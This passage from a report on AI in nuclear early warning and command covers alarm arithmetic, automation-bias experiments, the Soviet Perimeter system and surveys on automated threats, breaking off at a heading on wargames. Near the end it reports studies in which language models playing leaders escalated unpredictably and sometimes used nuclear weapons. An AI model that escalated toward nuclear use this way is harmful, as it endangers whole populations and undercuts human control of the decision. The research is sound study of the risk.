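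Because searches take time, navies also have a reason to start tracking submarines before a crisis. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy could not be confident of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. He wanted it to follow each one from the start of every patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. If China noticed, it would see the United States practising part of a first strike in peacetime.

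## AI in early warning and nuclear command

A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the attack lands. This policy, called launch on warning, makes retaliation depend on the sensors that detect an attack and the links that carry the order to fire. American officials call these systems nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and they include satellites, radars, command posts, radios and the people who operate them.

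### From the sensor to the president

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the American system handles a warning of a missile attack. Infrared satellites would probably detect the attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. The rules then call for confirmation from an independent kind of sensor, such as ground radar. Officers compare the data in a threat conference over secure lines. If the evidence still points to an attack, they move to a missile attack conference, which coordinates the response. Only the president can order a launch. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase, and the president proves his identity with codes on a card. The Pentagon's command centre then sends short encrypted orders to the crews, who check them before firing.

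Missiles from another continent leave 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and missiles from a nearby submarine may leave only a few. The United States does not publish how long each step takes, so the table below is illustrative. It assumes that satellite warning arrives with 30 minutes left and radar warning with 15, roughly as for Soviet officers in 1983. It also allows five minutes for officers to assess the warning and five to send and carry out the order.

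| Minutes | Acting on satellites alone | Waiting for radar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left when the last sensor reports | 30 | 15 |
| Officers assess the warning | 5 | 5 |
| Order goes out and missiles launch | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the president | 20 | 5 |

On these assumptions, waiting for radar takes up 15 of the president's 20 minutes. Better software cannot shorten that wait, because radar cannot detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon. Software that cut the officers' assessment from five minutes to one would save four minutes. A government that trusted its satellites enough to skip the radar would gain all 15, so the biggest temptation may be to use AI to justify dropping the second check. If the missiles took only 15 minutes to arrive, the president would have five minutes even if he relied on satellites alone.

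Hays thinks a report from today's warning satellites might already be enough to wake the president. The military certified those satellites for nuclear warning through a long, secret process. It is now adding large networks of cheaper satellites, and Hays asks how much weight officers should give their data, which may be lower in quality and lack the same certification.

Instead of launching on warning, the United States could wait until the first warheads explode or until the whole attack is over. Its plans contain elements of all three approaches, and it deliberately keeps rivals uncertain about which it would choose. Submarines at sea make waiting possible. The pressure to launch on warning comes mainly from missiles in silos, which an attacker can target in advance.

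### What governments have said, and what they are doing

The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded American nuclear forces, repeated this to the Senate in March 2025, but also said that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. The defence law for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the rule that humans must act to carry out a launch order. Official policy therefore keeps AI from launching weapons but allows it to help prepare the decision.

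According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software in DIU's request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, would combine video, satellite images, radar and secret intelligence into a continuously updated picture. New data must reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. The software must attach a confidence score to each alert and show its reasoning and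 sources. It must also support an analyst who works through each alert, a human who only supervises, or a fully automated process.

The DIU request does not mention nuclear command. But missile defence and nuclear warning share satellites and radars, so a successful tool could plausibly end up informing nuclear decisions.

Experts disagree about whether AI is already part of NC3. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable thought it was, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, found no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems.

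The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI. American warning satellites of the 1970s already used software to pick out missile exhaust, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. The disagreement is also about what counts as part of NC3. The American agency that analyses satellite images uses machine learning to sort them, and planners use the images to choose targets, including nuclear ones. Shanahan considered indirect influence of this kind almost certain.

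Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argued that AI could lower the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning, provided that humans kept exercising judgement rather than merely approving a machine's recommendations. They urged the Pentagon to specify what its promise of a human in the loop required. Their follow-up, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, for example on protecting NC3 from cyber attack. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. An AI launch system therefore looks remote, but Shanahan expects AI to affect nuclear decisions anyway, including through intelligence analysis.

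Much less is public about China and Russia. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this leaves it free to use AI in early warning. It has been building early-warning satellites and radars, and American officials believe it is moving towards launch on warning. Such a system would probably include software to sort the data, though this is an inference from the sensors' technical requirements.

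Horowitz lists Britain, China, France and the United States as governments that have ruled AI out of key nuclear decisions. Russia is not on the list, but its absence does not show that it uses AI for such decisions. The Dead Hand suggests that Moscow has been willing to accept more automation than Washington, but a system from the 1980s is weak evidence about machine learning in Russian early warning today.

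Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI when they are less sure that their forces could survive a first strike. If he is right, the United States has less reason to automate than most nuclear powers, especially those with small or exposed arsenals. He offers this as a theory because there is hardly any evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

### What an alarm means

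Suppose a warning system catches 999 attacks in 1,000 and gives a false alarm in 1 quiet watch period in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, so it need not be 99.9 per cent.

If the chance of an attack in each watch period is 1 in 10,000, ten million periods would contain 1,000 attacks, and the system would catch 999 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 9,999,000 periods. An alarm would therefore have about a 9 per cent chance of being real (999 out of 10,998).

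Now suppose the rival has raised its alert level, perhaps only to show resolve, and this has raised the chance of attack to 1 in 100. Ten million such periods would contain 99,900 real alarms and 9,900 false ones. An alarm from the same equipment would now have a 91 per cent chance of being real.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that an alarm is real, with false alarms in 1 period in 1,000 | The same, with false alarms in 1 period in 10,000 |
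| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

A tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be a remarkable engineering achievement, lifts the 9 per cent only to 50. The rival's alert does far more. The reason is easiest to see in odds, where an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by a fixed number:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

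Here that number is 0.999/0.001, or 999. Making an attack a hundred times more likely therefore has about the same effect on the odds that an alarm is real as making false alarms a hundred times rarer.

The peacetime figure of 1 in 10,000 is probably much too high, because it implies a nuclear attack about every nine years if a watch period is an eight-hour shift. The top row is closer to ordinary conditions, in which an officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right. Stanislav Petrov would have found his 1983 alarm much harder to dismiss during the Cuban missile crisis.

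In the threshold model, a state with L1 = 60 and L2 = 100 strikes when it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. It waits if an alarm raises its estimate to 9 per cent, but strikes if the alarm raises it to 91 per cent. A leader who raises an alert to send a message therefore also changes how the rival's officers will read their next false alarm.

This is why the rule about two kinds of sensor is valuable. If a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and its errors are unrelated to theirs, both will give a false alarm in only one quiet period in a million. With a prior chance of attack of 1 in 10,000, an alarm from both is real 99 per cent of the time. But if the radar also gives a false alarm in one in ten of the cases where the satellites do, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Depp and Scharre ask whether AI needs a similar rule, with two separate programs trained on different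 data. Such a rule would help only to the extent that the programs make different mistakes, and two programs trained on similar simulations might well make the same ones.

### What AI could improve

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, makes the optimistic case for AI in early warning in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists. American warning systems already rely on highly automated processing of infrared and radar data. AI could speed up the assessment by comparing new signals with records of earlier launches, and could quickly add intelligence about a rival's readiness and patrols. Long accepts that AI might cause a false alarm, but thinks this risk is probably modest compared with that of the existing semi-automated system.

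AI could also monitor the sensors themselves. Agahi suggests that software could look for odd patterns in their readings that point to a fault, and notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms. Hays writes that if the data were clearer, more people could confer for longer before the president had to decide.

In one of those past failures, in 1979, a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian warning command. Officers held a threat conference but went no further, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Software that compared the screens with the sensor data could have exposed the error within seconds, but software that only judged whether the picture looked like an attack might have made things worse, since the tape's makers had designed it to look like one.

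Long's suggestion about adding intelligence on readiness could lead officers to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software takes into account that the rival is on alert and so puts the chance of an attack at 91 per cent. An officer who thinks this figure comes from the sensors alone may then allow for the alert again and end up at 99.9 per cent. The American procedures of the 1970s, which let political intelligence count as one of two sources, had a related weakness. It would be safer to show the sensor evidence and the political evidence separately.

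### Scarce data and time saved

Nobody has records of a large nuclear attack, so Horowitz expects engineers to train warning software on simulated ones, which he thinks makes accidents and hidden flaws more likely. Long sees plenty of historical data, but the two are discussing different tasks. Software can learn to tell a missile from a cloud because sensors have recorded decades of missile tests and space launches. It cannot learn from records how to tell an attack from an unannounced test, a conventional strike or a single unauthorised launch. Agahi similarly argues that recognising a threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

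The data shortage also makes the software hard to test. Engineers can easily measure an error rate of 1 in 1,000 on ordinary days, because there are so many, but they cannot measure how often the software would go wrong on the worst day of a crisis, with radars jammed and satellites under attack. An enemy or a third party might also hack the software or feed it false signals. If officers cannot see how the program reaches its conclusions, they may have no way to tell whether a high confidence score reflects good evidence or an error caused by unfamiliar conditions. The US Air Force's missile-recognition program, for example, still reported high confidence in a new setting where it was mostly wrong.

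The other worry is how the minutes AI saves would be used. A president could use them to think or to wait for radar confirmation. But planners could also use them to prepare a faster response, and a rival expecting this could speed up too. A speaker at the Federation's roundtable warned that delay can calm a crisis, because slow human channels give diplomats time to work. The Pentagon's official language is mostly about speed. There is little reason to assume a leader will get the extra minutes unless procedures reserve them for checking.

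Horowitz thinks people may trust a technology too much when it is new, because enthusiasm runs ahead of performance, and too little later, if it improves faster than its reputation. Early-warning software would be most dangerous in the first period, especially if a government had already cut the number of officers on watch.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is trusting a machine too much. Its opposite, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both in cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of 9,000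 adults in nine countries.

Each person looked at ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right. The results below come from easier rounds, in which people could check the answer themselves and an AI had contradicted their first choice.

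| Result | Public | Cadets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Kept a wrong answer against the AI's right one | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the machine's advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested machine as for one still in training, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. Both groups ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

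This is encouraging, but training may not be the whole explanation. In practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so the cadets had more reason to trust their own judgement. The groups still differed after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so skill probably does not explain all of the difference. The cadets were also volunteers who took the survey three years after the public did, and nothing depended on their answers.

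In the full nine-country survey, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. A short course on AI might therefore do a watch officer more harm than good.

Automation bias is probably worse in early warning than in the aircraft test because officers rarely see a false alarm. In the example above, with one false alarm in 1,000 eight-hour shifts, a warning post staffed around the clock would have one about every 11 months. An officer who worked 230 of those shifts a year would see one only about every four years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with erratic ones. Operators also get less practice in doubting a warning system as it improves. The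 aircraft test could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no alert.

A state with submarines at sea can still retaliate later if it rejects a real alarm, but it may start a nuclear war if it accepts a false one. But overriding a system is dangerous when the system indicates no threat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode the system under extreme stress.

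### What a human in the loop can check

Petrov could question his alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and knew the satellite system was new. A future officer using an AI warning system might see only a map, a label and a confidence score. An officer who has no other information and approves whatever appears adds a delay and a formal approval, but doesn't independently check the warning.

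The wording of a program's report can matter a good deal. Depp and Scharre imagine a program that detects a missile being fuelled and could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the program detected and might lead an analyst to look for more evidence. "Preparing to launch" is a conclusion about intentions, which could be wrong because the missile's crew may be carrying out an exercise or raising their readiness as a signal. A program that reported "preparing to launch" would have interpreted the fuelling before any human saw the report.

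Depp and Scharre also ask whether officers should see the raw data, and which steps count as "critical to informing" a president's decision. A loose reading of the American promise would let a general simply read out an algorithm's recommendation, while a strict reading would require people to examine the evidence and reach their own view. Humans were in the loop both times when American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The two shootdowns happened because the operators did not fully understand the automated system they were supervising. Depp and Scharre also argue that people cannot watch a machine for hours and be relied on to step in at the right moment.

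Even a careful officer may not know where AI has been used. If software sorted the satellite images and summarised the intelligence reports, it influenced how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. In the arithmetic above, an error in that estimate can matter more than an error in the missile detector. Shanahan wants leaders to know what part AI played in any assessment that reaches them, but warns that they may have no time to ask in a real crisis.

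Keeping a human in the loop ensures that someone is responsible and can refuse to act. To make that person a real check, a government would have to give officers raw sensor data, a source of information that does not pass through the same software, and enough time to use both. It would also have to accept that officers will sometimes reject a true warning.

### Cyber attacks on sensors and links

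Hays begins his hypothetical nuclear crisis with months of cyber attacks. Intruders map weak points in American NC3 and try to corrupt the data used to train AI. Many of the older systems were analogue. Their digital replacements will be faster and easier to connect, but will give intruders more ways in. AI can help attackers find flaws in the new software, and help defenders find and fix them first.

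The fear of such an attack makes striking early more attractive, even if the attack never comes. A government that expects to lose its radars and radio links in the first minutes of a war also expects to suffer more if it waits, which raises L2 in the threshold model. With L1 at 60, raising L2 from 100 to 150 lowers the threshold for striking first from 60 per cent to 40 per cent.

An intrusion is also hard to interpret. Code for reading messages on a command network may look much like code for shutting the network down. Nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, which adds to the confusion. Hays notes that the main American satellites for nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military traffic. If those satellites failed during a crisis, officers would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a conventional attack or preparation for a first strike.

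Cutting every link would be difficult. The United States sends launch orders by satellite, by several kinds of radio, and from aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines under water. Submarines at sea also give a government less reason to fire when its links fail, because a crew that the enemy cannot find can wait for an order while others repair the links.

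## Automatic retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and an experiment on automated threats

According to Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet leaders from Leonid Brezhnev's day onwards feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, in what strategists call a decapitating attack. Only a few people could authorise the use of Soviet nuclear weapons, so an attacker that killed them and cut their communications might prevent retaliation even if hundreds of missiles survived. In the 1970s Soviet engineers designed a backup called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. The better evidence suggests that people in a bunker would still have had to give the order to fire, although popular accounts often describe a machine that would have fired the Soviet arsenal by itself.

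### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems physically could not carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which connected the links to the missiles. This command did not launch anything, so leaders could send it before they were sure of an attack. It also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch later, under strict conditions.

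Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, described four steps, which ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises:

1. Officials turned the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions by measuring ground shocks, radiation and air pressure.
3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system tried to contact the political and military leaders. By Yarynich's account, if the link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down, because someone was presumably alive to give orders.
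4. If nobody could be reached, authority to launch passed to officers in a deep bunker.

Accounts differ on who would have been in the bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions a single man with a launch button, while Hoffman describes three duty officers.

The officers would have fired rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, says these rockets would have broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then have launched without action by their crews.

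On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches were a rehearsal of this procedure. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and a missile there took off for a target area in Kamchatka.

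### How automatic it was

After interviewing Russians who designed and ran the system, Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. In a reply to a reader under the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig objected to a similar passage by Blair. He accepted that missiles could leave their silos without local crews, but said this had little or nothing to do with whether a machine would decide to retaliate.

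Soviet designers originally planned for Perimeter to launch the command rockets automatically. A leader who saw the first signs of an attack would turn the system on, and it would launch the rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. According to the 2001 chapter, the designers rejected this plan partly because the countdown might have been impossible to stop.

Former Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether the system was automatic when an American defence contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s. The interviews are part of a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) made public. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said Russia had a system that would launch everything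 automatically. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said the military leadership had rejected the automatic design on Korobushin's advice.

A Soviet document from 1985 supports Podvig's account. Oleg Belyakov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Perimeter was entering service at about that time, so he would have had little reason to complain if it had been fully automatic. It is unknown how freely the officers in the bunker could have refused to launch. They would have had evidence of nuclear explosions, no word from Moscow and probably little other information.

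### What is known of it today

Russia still has Perimeter, if its generals are right. The commander of the missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty, as Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports. A retired colonel had claimed that Russia took it out of service in June 1995. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, said that Perimeter was working and had even been improved, according to Russian press reports translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*

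Neither general explained what had changed. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin wanted officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed claims that Perimeter's central component uses artificial intelligence, but adds that its characteristics are unknown. Dmitry Medvedev's public reminder about the Dead Hand in 2025 does not show how the system works.

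### A reason to wait

Podvig (2006) notes in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that launch on warning requires procedures that favour a quick response, which makes a mistaken launch more likely. With Perimeter, Soviet leaders could instead turn the system on and wait for proof of an attack, knowing that their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

An example shows how much waiting could reduce the risk of retaliating by mistake. In the previous section, an alarm had a 9 per cent chance of being real when the prior chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000. A leader who launched on such alarms would be wrong ten times for every time he was right. If he turned on Perimeter instead, a false alarm could lead to retaliation only if the sensors also reported explosions that had not happened and the links to the leadership failed. Suppose that while the system is on, the chance of the sensor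 error is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of the links failing is 1 in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But an earthquake might both shake the sensors and break the cables. If the links fail in half the cases in which the sensors are wrong, the chance of both failures rises to 1 in 2,000. Even then, the officers in the bunker could refuse to launch.

RAND lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war. A real explosion could also mislead the system. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. If that explosion destroyed Moscow, it would meet both of Perimeter's conditions even though no larger attack was coming, and someone would have to notice that there had been only one explosion.

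Perimeter protected the launch order but not the missiles. As Yesin said, Russia could fire only the missiles that survived the first strike. This limitation mattered less if a small number was enough to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig concludes that Soviet forces were under no pressure to "use them or lose them". A government that thought it needed most of its missiles to retaliate would gain much less from a system like Perimeter.

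### Why secrecy mattered

Perimeter could not deter an American president who did not know about it, because he could still believe that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* fails to deter for the same reason, since the Soviet Union does not tell anyone about it in time. Belyakov had seen this problem, and his 1985 memorandum proposed activating the automatic system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary".

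A 2018 Russian news agency report cited experts who thought that the wider system that included Perimeter was one of the most important reasons the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. That is hard to believe if the retired colonel was right that Washington learned of Perimeter only in 1993. American intelligence may have known more, since officials confirmed important details for Blair, but no public evidence shows that this knowledge restrained anyone.

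Perimeter could make Soviet leaders more patient even though it was secret, because they knew about it. The United States would have benefited from that patience without knowing the reason for it, but its planners may have feared a hasty Soviet launch more than they needed to. Podvig reports that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States, and he doubts that American officials would have believed an explanation. They had been sceptical of the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

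Announcing that the system was on could also have backfired. A government planning a first strike would expect retaliation against its own capital, so it too would have reason to turn on its backup system beforehand. An American president who received Belyakov's notification could have taken it as a warning not to attack or as a sign that the Soviet Union was about to attack.

### Proposals for an American version

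The United States dealt with the danger of decapitation partly by delegating authority to people, under conditions much like Perimeter's. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that America needed its own Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) outlines the case for such a system. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond. They could cripple American command links before anyone ordered retaliation, or push a president into a bad decision. An automated system would make retaliation more certain, which should discourage an attack.

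This argument combines two problems that need different solutions. Perimeter made retaliation more certain by waiting for nuclear explosions, so it did not need to be fast. An American system that also waited would help if the president were dead, but so would a general with delegated authority, who could also notice that something was wrong. A system that fired on warning alone would save time, but it would have no officer like Stanislav Petrov to doubt a false alarm, which could start a war.

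Schwartz and Horowitz list other objections. Automated systems can malfunction. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading in the 2010 "flash crash" wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Hackers might also trigger or disable the system. Engineers can at least read the fixed rules of a system like Perimeter, but a machine-learning system could fail for reasons its operators do not understand.

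In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch and recommend stronger second-strike forces instead. American submarines already provide such a force.

### Testing an automated threat

The Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether an aggressor could use automation to keep what it had seized. A computer has no fear of dying, so a leader who gives it control commits himself more firmly than he could with a speech, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

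They tested this on British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, it is 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

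In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, a computer would decide "rather than Putin", and Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order to his military. In the second, they also confirm that the automated system is on.

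The first study, in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 citizens to different versions. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 citizens and dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because they might have exaggerated the difference. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both shorter versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
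| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses its red line | Up 12.3 points | Up | About 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch if NATO does not cross it | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

In the first study, strong opposition to crossing Russia's red line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. But 42 to 47 per cent of respondents supported crossing it whichever threat they read about, perhaps because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and some people thought Russia was bluffing.

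No single effect appeared in all three studies. Both groups of citizens found automated threats more believable, but only the first group was significantly less willing to resist them. The MPs were less willing to resist an automated threat, but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. The MPs' result fits poorly with the theory that people give way because they find an automated threat more credible.

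Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their 39 per cent estimate when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. The 9-point difference among MPs also represents only about ten people. Because each MP read both versions, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that such designs work well.

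In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) expected automation to provoke a backlash, with more fear of Russia, more support for military spending and less for nuclear disarmament. Among the 800 citizens, the automated threat made no significant difference to any of these compared with the ordinary nuclear threat. It did provoke a backlash compared with a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. An explicit nuclear threat had probably already alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

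### Proving that a machine is in control

The scenario told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government would seldom know this. Russia would be very unlikely to show NATO the program's source code, since NATO might find a weakness in it. An inspection would also prove little, as with missile-tracking software.

A demonstration could show that the equipment works, but not that it is switched on during a crisis. Rivals may also fail to recognise a demonstration, as American intelligence apparently did in 1984.

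The hardest thing to prove would be that nobody can turn the system off. If Putin kept a secret way to cancel the launch, he would still be making the final decision, and his threat would be no more believable than before. NATO would expect him to want one, since leaders dislike giving up control over such decisions. He also has a reason to lie, because if automated threats work, he could get the same effect with less risk by announcing a machine and leaving it off.

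Doubt would probably reduce the effect. Suppose people who believe in the machine respond as in the first study and people who don't respond as they would to an ordinary threat. If someone gives the machine a probability r of being on, the perceived chance of nuclear use rises by

r × 12.3 points

With r at 50 per cent, the rise is about 6 points, and with r at 20 per cent it is about 2.5.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can frighten people without being certain, and that uncertainty may itself make them cautious. The MPs' answers give this some support. A government might also find the claim easier to believe if Russia were losing a war, if its leader were known to distrust his generals, or if spies and intercepted messages supported it. The experiment did not test this, and Schwartz and Horowitz want future studies to do so. Until then, their results are best read as showing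 the effect of an automated threat that everyone believes.

### Why holding back may not be safe

Automation can also weaken the assurance that goes with a threat. If Putin makes the final decision, NATO can avoid a nuclear attack by keeping its aircraft away, provided he keeps his word. If a computer decides, NATO's safety also depends on Russian sensors being accurate.

In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear attack by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the red line and by more than 13 points if it did not. By respondents' own estimates, automation made resisting Russia more dangerous but obeying no safer by comparison, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from separate questions. Respondents still became more opposed to resisting, perhaps because they were frightened or because they expected the danger to end once NATO gave way.

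Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could help the side making the threat, as in other kinds of brinkmanship. But that fear gives the target a reason to give way only if giving way lowers the risk. In the Estonian scenario, Russia would need its threat for as long as it occupied the country, so the machine would probably stay on after NATO backed down. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake each day, the risk would be 3 per cent over a month and 31 per cent over a year. Russia would run this risk too, which is a good reason to doubt that it would ever turn such a machine on.

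The trigger in the scenario would also make mistakes much more likely than Perimeter's did. A nuclear explosion is rare and hard to confuse with anything else, whereas strike aircraft routinely take off for patrols and exercises, and a sensor can't detect their purpose. When Brezhnev received news of an American nuclear alert in 1973, he chose to wait for an explanation, which a machine programmed to launch at the first sign of NATO aircraft would not do.

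NATO would then have a strong reason to disable the machine by jamming its sensors or cutting its links. This would be dangerous against a system like Perimeter, because lost contact with the leadership is one of its conditions for retaliation.

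## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter followed rules its designers had fixed in advance. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, learns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions nobody anticipated, including what a leader should do in a nuclear crisis. It could affect a nuclear decision without being linked to the weapons, by summarising intelligence, predicting the rival's next move or ranking the options. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), the American military used Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and xAI has agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems.

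A leader who relied on such advice might send different signals or interpret a rival's alert differently. Researchers have mostly studied this by having models play the leaders, which differs from advising a person who can reject the advice.

### Earlier wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reported on a RAND wargame that combined human players with autonomous systems. It called for deterrence theory, which had mostly concerned people trying to understand other people, to take machines into account. According to an article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, humans will have to deter machines, machines will have to deter humans, and machines will have to deter each other.

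Language models let researchers simulate crises without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues tested five models. In each run, one model controlled eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in patterns the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

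### The rules of Payne's game

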